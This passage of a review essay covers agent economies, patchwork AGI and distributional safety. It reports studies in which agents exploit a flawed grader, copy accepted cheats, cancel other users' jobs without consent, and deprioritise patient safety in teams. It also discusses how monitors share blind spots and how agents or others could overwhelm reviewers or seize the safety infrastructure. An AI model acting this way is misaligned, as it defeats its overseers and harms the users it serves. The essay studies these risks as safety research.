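Tomašev and colleagues propose countering unequal bargaining power with an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. In the version for agents, every user receives the same amount of digital currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. Users can spend more of their currency on what they care about most.

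The result is fair by Dworkin's standard if it passes the envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Write v_i(j) for the value that user i places on what user j bought, and m_j for j's unspent credits. If one unspent credit is worth one unit of value, the test requires

v_i(i) + m_i ≥ v_i(j) + m_j, for every pair of users i and j

Suppose users A and B have 100 credits each and their agents bid for two hotel rooms, X and Y.

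| User | Value of room X | Value of room Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50 |

At prices of 30 credits for room X and 5 for room Y, A takes X and has 70 credits left, while B takes Y and has 95 left. Neither envies the other. A values its own room and remaining credits at 80 + 70 = 150 and B's at 40 + 95 = 135, while B values its own at 50 + 95 = 145 and A's at 60 + 70 = 130.

Now suppose B's agent is weak and estimates that Y is worth only 10 to B. Both agents try to buy X until it costs 40 credits more than Y, when A's agent switches to Y. If X then costs 50 and Y costs 5, B can end up with X and 50 credits, worth 60 + 50 = 110 to B, while A's bundle of Y and 95 credits would be worth 50 + 95 = 145 to B. B has good reason to envy A, but B's agent would miss this because it values A's bundle at only 10 + 95 = 105. The paper also allows a version of the test that uses the agents'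 preferences instead of the users', and this outcome would pass it.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid better or make better use of what they buy. They also note that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Even a perfect bid may reflect what a user wants now rather than what would be good for that user later, a problem raised in the 2024 chapter on well-being.

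Experiments suggest that agents may bid poorly in practice. The economic case for bids is that an agent's operator may know its costs and abilities better than any central planner. *MarketBench* (2026) tests whether agents can supply this knowledge by stating their price and chance of success before they receive a software task. Using a variety of agents helped, but the agents judged their own abilities poorly, which limited the gains. Bidding to do a job differs from bidding for a hotel room, but both depend on an accurate estimate.

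*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares formal rules for pairing participants with free negotiation between their agents, and concludes that designed rules are necessary to prevent market failure. However, the agents' understanding of the rules varied by model, and some descriptions of the rules may have been too complex for them. A simple auction that every agent can follow might therefore be fairer in practice than a more sophisticated one.

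### Markets with a mission

An auction serves whatever its users want. Tomašev and colleagues suggest pursuing public goals through "mission economies", an idea associated with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, in which a goal such as slowing climate change shapes the market's rewards. Agents could earn a special currency for verified progress towards the goal. Agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because programmers can write the rules directly into the payments. A town could similarly use a local currency, which might also stop a failure in its market from spreading.

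Kirchherr and colleagues made five criticisms of mission-oriented policy in 2023. They argued that planners can treat a disputed goal as obviously good, rely too much on control from above, involve too narrow a group, favour particular industries and overlook side effects. Tomašev and colleagues accept these criticisms and respond that societies should choose missions democratically and that markets should reward outcomes rather than a solution chosen in advance.

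This deals with favouritism better than with side effects. If agents earn credits for every tonne of pollution removed from a river, they could earn as much by moving it to a lake as by preventing it. The paper describes the general problem, known as reward hacking, and recommends designing objectives carefully. Agents that search quickly for profitable strategies could make such loopholes more harmful.

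### Identity, oversight and liability

These markets all need a way to identify who is trading. The proposal gives each agent a lasting digital identity and a set of verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed certificates. A marketplace might certify that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales. A buyer's agent can check the signature, but it still has to trust the marketplace to have reported the sales accurately.

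Equal budgets also give people a reason to create fake users. In a market with 900 honest users, someone who registers 100 fake ones would receive a tenth of all the credits. Proof of personhood would tie each budget to one real human, for example through connections to people who are already verified or through an iris scan. The first method could exclude people with few contacts, and the second requires users to trust whoever runs the scanner.

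Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, would let a buyer's agent prove that it can pay without disclosing its budget. This could prevent some of the overpayment that Zhu and colleagues observed, provided the agent does not mention the budget in conversation. Parts of the infrastructure already exist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised systems for agent economies, cites a payments protocol from Google and a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers that is very hard to alter.

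Because agents trade too quickly for people to check every transaction, Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. AI monitors watch the market and flag possible fraud or instability. Automated adjudicators can freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. This keeps the human workload manageable, but the experts see only what the automated tiers pass on. If the monitors run on the same model as the trading agents, they may miss the same problems.

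The paper ends with five recommendations:

| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Liability | Hold a coordinated group of agents accountable as a single entity, much as the law treats a company |
| Open standards | Let agents from different providers find one another, negotiate and trade securely |
| Oversight | Combine automated monitoring and containment with human review |
| Pilot programmes | Test small agent economies under regulators' supervision, for example on a university's energy grid |
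| Work and welfare | Train people to work with agents and strengthen the social safety net |

The liability proposal avoids having to find the one faulty agent in a large group. But a temporary group of agents, unlike a company, may have no assets for a court to seize, so the law would still have to decide which people or firms pay. Open standards prevent a few companies from locking users in, but they also make it easier for problems to spread between markets, which is the risk that lower permeability should reduce. The paper describes the record of retraining workers as limited and proposes adding measures such as portable benefits and negative income taxes.

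The pilots are the most useful recommendation, because they could show which of the others work. Simulations are a cheaper first step. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source simulation in which agents for invented consumers and businesses search, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure the benefits and look for manipulation and bias.

### Do agents need a market?

The auction is designed on the assumption that each user should have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In its 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

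With the computing budget, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the key request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message had reached its working memory.

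The coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request, but better rules for the agents often closed the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending a call. With Opus 5, the agents following these rules succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when they had a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not.

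None of these teams used prices, so the results do not test the auction. They support designing an economy in advance, since agents left to coordinate on their own did badly. But the remedies that worked were ordinary rules and a team lead, which need no currency.

Prices could also do harm in a clinic. Even with equal budgets, a seriously ill patient would have to give up other things to outbid healthier people, and a weak agent might bid too little. A rule that puts urgent patients first avoids both problems. Tomašev and colleagues accept that markets cannot capture every human need. They also cite a warning that unrestricted blockchain-based organisations could weaken the states that keep some things from being bought and sold.

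A more basic limit is that a blockchain can't show whether a record was true when an agent wrote it, only that nobody has altered it since. In the group bookings, Claude Opus 5 judged that agents had made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, some of which used that same model. A permanent ledger would have preserved those claims along with the accurate ones, although it would also have helped an investigator trace who made them.

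The best defence of markets is that there is often no neutral coordinator. Rival companies are unlikely to give one agent all their private information, and whoever controls it could favour some users. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 traffic study by Geffner and colleagues, in which planners that directly controlled most vehicles could not find strategies that were both worthwhile for each individual and resilient to competition. The best overall result in that setting required decentralised competition. This is a good argument for markets between rivals that trade computing power or hotel rooms, but it is much weaker for a clinic, which already has someone in charge and a reason to put the sickest patients first.

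## Could general AI emerge from many agents, and how would it be made safe?

Agents that trade hotel rooms could also buy skills from one another, and together they might do work that none of them could do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the extreme case a patchwork AGI, a network that amounts to an AGI although no single member is one. Most safety methods are designed for an AGI that arrives as one system, which its developer can test before release. With a patchwork AGI, there might be nobody who could run that test, or even notice that there was an AGI to test.

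### How a patchwork could form

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models, which may answer doctoral-level science questions and then fail at something trivial. Developers also surround models with software, called scaffolding, which often improves an agent's work in one field but worsens it in others. Cost adds to this specialisation, because the best models are more expensive than most tasks justify, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough.

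Common protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent then connect these specialists. An agent called an orchestrator can divide up a task and assign each part to the best specialist. Agents might also hire each other directly, without an orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. No agent could have produced the report alone, but only because each has a different tool. If A could search, read documents and run code, it could write the report by itself, as many current agents can.

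General ability could build up slowly in such a network or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It would depend on how cheaply firms can install agents, since high costs would keep the network sparse. Some members could be human. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

They credit Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from one agent. Their own contribution is to work out what this means for safety. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, a 2026 essay by Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika for the DeepMind Institute, also suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. Because the essay comes from people connected to Google, it adds little independent support.

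*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further, arguing that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would already count as general intelligence because human ability is mostly specialised too. *Position* (2026) makes a mathematical case for agent systems that appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which rules out a method that performs perfectly on every conceivable task. But people only need AI to do human tasks, and the theorem applies to both networks of agents and single models.

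A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there might be no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable, closely connected core. A fair test would have to give the best single agent the same tools and computing power as the network. Otherwise, the network might look more intelligent simply because it had more resources.

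### Do stronger single models weaken the case?

Even in the revised version of the paper, Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The three-hour figure is now out of date, because by late 2026 models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list much larger achievements, such as moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

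This progress weakens the argument from uneven skills, because if one model can do nearly everything, a single system may well become an AGI before any network of weaker agents does. The argument from cost holds up better. Genewein and colleagues note that such achievements are possible today only at great expense, which gives firms a reason to give routine work to cheaper agents. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a $1 billion job would cost about $250,000 after six years. But the newest models will probably still cost more than older ones, so firms should still have a reason to use cheaper agents.

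As models get stronger, the network may also contain fewer weak specialists that depend on one another and more copies of a few strong models working in parallel. The prediction that a group of agents would become an AGI before a single model looks weaker than it did in 2025. But Genewein and colleagues consider large groups of agents one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new AI methods and recursive improvement. The safety of groups would therefore matter even if a single model became an AGI first, as Tomašev and colleagues also point out.

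### Four layers of defence

Distributional AGI safety is a proposal to make the network of agents and its rules safe, as well as each agent. It would place the agents in a sandbox economy with controlled links to the outside world and protect that economy with four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or unprofitable | Deposits that misbehaving agents lose, automatic halts, charges for harm to others |
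| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, containment of each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules miss | Risk indicators, independent investigators, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

A fee on redundant data shows how market design might work. Agents often look up facts in a shared database. An agent that fills it with near-copies makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, and usually loses little by doing so. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a Pigouvian tax, a charge that reflects the harm an action does to others. Software would compare the meaning of each new entry with that of verified entries already in the database and set the fee based on their similarity.

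Suppose a complete duplicate costs other users 10 cents in extra searching, and the fee is proportional to the overlap. An entry with 95% overlap would cost 9.5 cents to submit, and one with 10% overlap would cost 1 cent. An agent that earns 3 cents per entry would stop submitting near-copies but keep submitting new material.

The hard part is judging what an entry is worth. A second hospital's report of a drug's side effect may overlap almost completely with the first, yet the confirmation is valuable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that setting the fee would require estimates of value suited to each problem. A fabricated claim, by contrast, may resemble nothing in the database, so its author would pay very little unless someone checked whether it was true.

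No layer is reliable enough alone, and the combination is strong only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss 0.1⁴ of them, or one in 10,000. But suppose 2% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness common to every layer. Each layer could still miss 10% overall, but at least 2%, or 200 times as many, would get past all four.

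These safeguards are likely to share weaknesses. The AI judges that decide whether agents have completed their contracts, and the market's AI monitors, could run on the same model as the agents. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, though Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that such copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. Monitoring, investigation and liability also rely on the same activity logs, so a false entry could undermine all three.

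A partly sealed market could also leak, because any link that lets useful work out could let out a dangerous capability. Human approval of important actions would help until there were too many to review. If agents proposed 100,000 such actions a day and a careful reviewer could check 200, the market would need 500 reviewers. A capable group of agents could also deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

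Someone also has to run the identity registry, the logs and the emergency stops. A company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself could take over this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Dividing control among several bodies would make a takeover harder, but it could slow an emergency stop. Tomašev and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't resolve it.

### How harm passes down a chain

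A patchwork depends on agents handing work to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and that both sides need to know who is accountable for the result.

How much supervision a task needs depends partly on its verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so it matters little which agent wrote it. Open-ended research is harder to check and needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Reversibility matters too, since a user can discard a bad email draft but can't take back an email that an agent has sent. Deleting a database is easy to verify but may be impossible to undo, so checking afterwards may be too late.

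Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Suppose a clinic asks agent A to cut its storage costs. A tells agent B to clear out files that nobody has opened for five years, and B tells agent C to delete a folder that happens to contain childhood vaccination records. C has permission to delete the folder and no instructions about patients, so it complies, and the clinic loses the records even though every agent did as it was told.

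Such mistakes are more likely in longer chains. If each handover has an independent 2% chance of losing an important condition, ten handovers will lose at least one about 18% of the time. The proposed remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", is for an agent to question a request that is technically permitted but ambiguous in context. If agents did this too often, they would add to the overload on human reviewers. To limit the questions, agents could consider whether an action is reversible. For example, C might archive the folder without asking, but ask before deleting it.

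Even a careful agent can't be sued or dismissed. In *Agent networks*, a response to the DeepMind Institute essay, Neely (2026) accepts that a person, an AI or a group can fill a role, but argues that a named person must be answerable for the whole system.

### What happens when agents work in groups

Experiments now provide some evidence of agents staying within their roles while a shared project goes wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so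 the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

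The teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task and a smaller share in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This supports the emphasis on clear responsibility in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

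Cheating can also spread within a group. Paglieri and five colleagues, including Tomašev, asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents could send messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the grading program. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

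The agents solved 37 problems without cheating in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grading program, and the method for exploiting it spread through the library within 27 minutes. Of the agents, 14% cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, refused to take part or complained. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, and Constantin describes the work as a case study. It shows that both cheating and resistance can emerge without anyone planning them, but not how common either would be elsewhere.

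Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what leads agents to cheat in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and were told to report such faults rather than cheat. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

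How often agents cheated depended on both the model and the task, so the 94% is not a general rate for groups of agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the others, but on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

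### Can records spread misconduct?

These results complicate the plan for a permanent record of what agents do, because agents that can read the record can learn from it how to cheat. Marking a cheat as rejected does not solve this. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Restricting access might help, but only if the check that controls it catches cheats reliably. In both studies, the automatic grader accepted the cheats, so a library limited to accepted work would still have shown them. Limiting it to work approved by Vaid's AI reviewer would have hidden nearly all of them. It is a reasonable guess that removing rejected cheats would stop the spread, but Vaid did not test this.

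Secrecy also makes it harder for honest agents to check and learn from one another's work. The Gemini agents that audited others' proofs could do so because the library was open. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full record for investigators, show agents only work that has passed an independent check, and give them a way to report problems. Tomašev and colleagues already propose limiting information about vulnerabilities to vetted overseers and designated monitoring systems.

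Warnings need to come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the cheat they had seen was unlabeled, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted in the record. The warning also had to appear in the team's chat, since a note in the record made almost no difference.

### Penalties instead of good intentions

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues present their framework as an answer to the call for distributional AGI safety. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because a capable model may develop other goals or drift into collusion with other agents, so they would rather make misconduct unprofitable. Their "governance graph" lists the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the behaviour that moves it from one to another. A monitor looks for violations, and a controller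 applies the penalties.

In their model, an agent that takes action a receives its usual payoff u(a) minus a penalty S(a):

u′(a) = u(a) − S(a)

If a monitor catches every violation, an agent does better by complying whenever the penalty is greater than the most it could gain by breaking the rules. An agent that could gain 10 credits by fixing prices would lose out if the fine were 12. If the monitor catches only one violation in four, the expected fine falls to 3 credits, and the fine would have to exceed 40 to deter the agent.

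The method also relies on agents responding to penalties. One version of Vaid's record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. They had only read about another agent's penalty, and being penalised themselves might have deterred them more. Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams that improved without penalties once one agent had clear responsibility, which suggests that Pierucci and colleagues give too little weight to instructions and roles.

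Their framework has an advantage in scale, as Osmond (2026) explains in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 checks, whereas regulators could check one set of rules and then monitor each agent. This saves less work when the danger is collusion, because detecting it requires comparing agents with one another.

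Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be public so that agents can predict the consequences and outsiders can audit the system. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers for intervention, since agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. Tax authorities combine the two approaches by publishing the rules and penalties but not how they choose which returns to audit. Agent markets could do the same.
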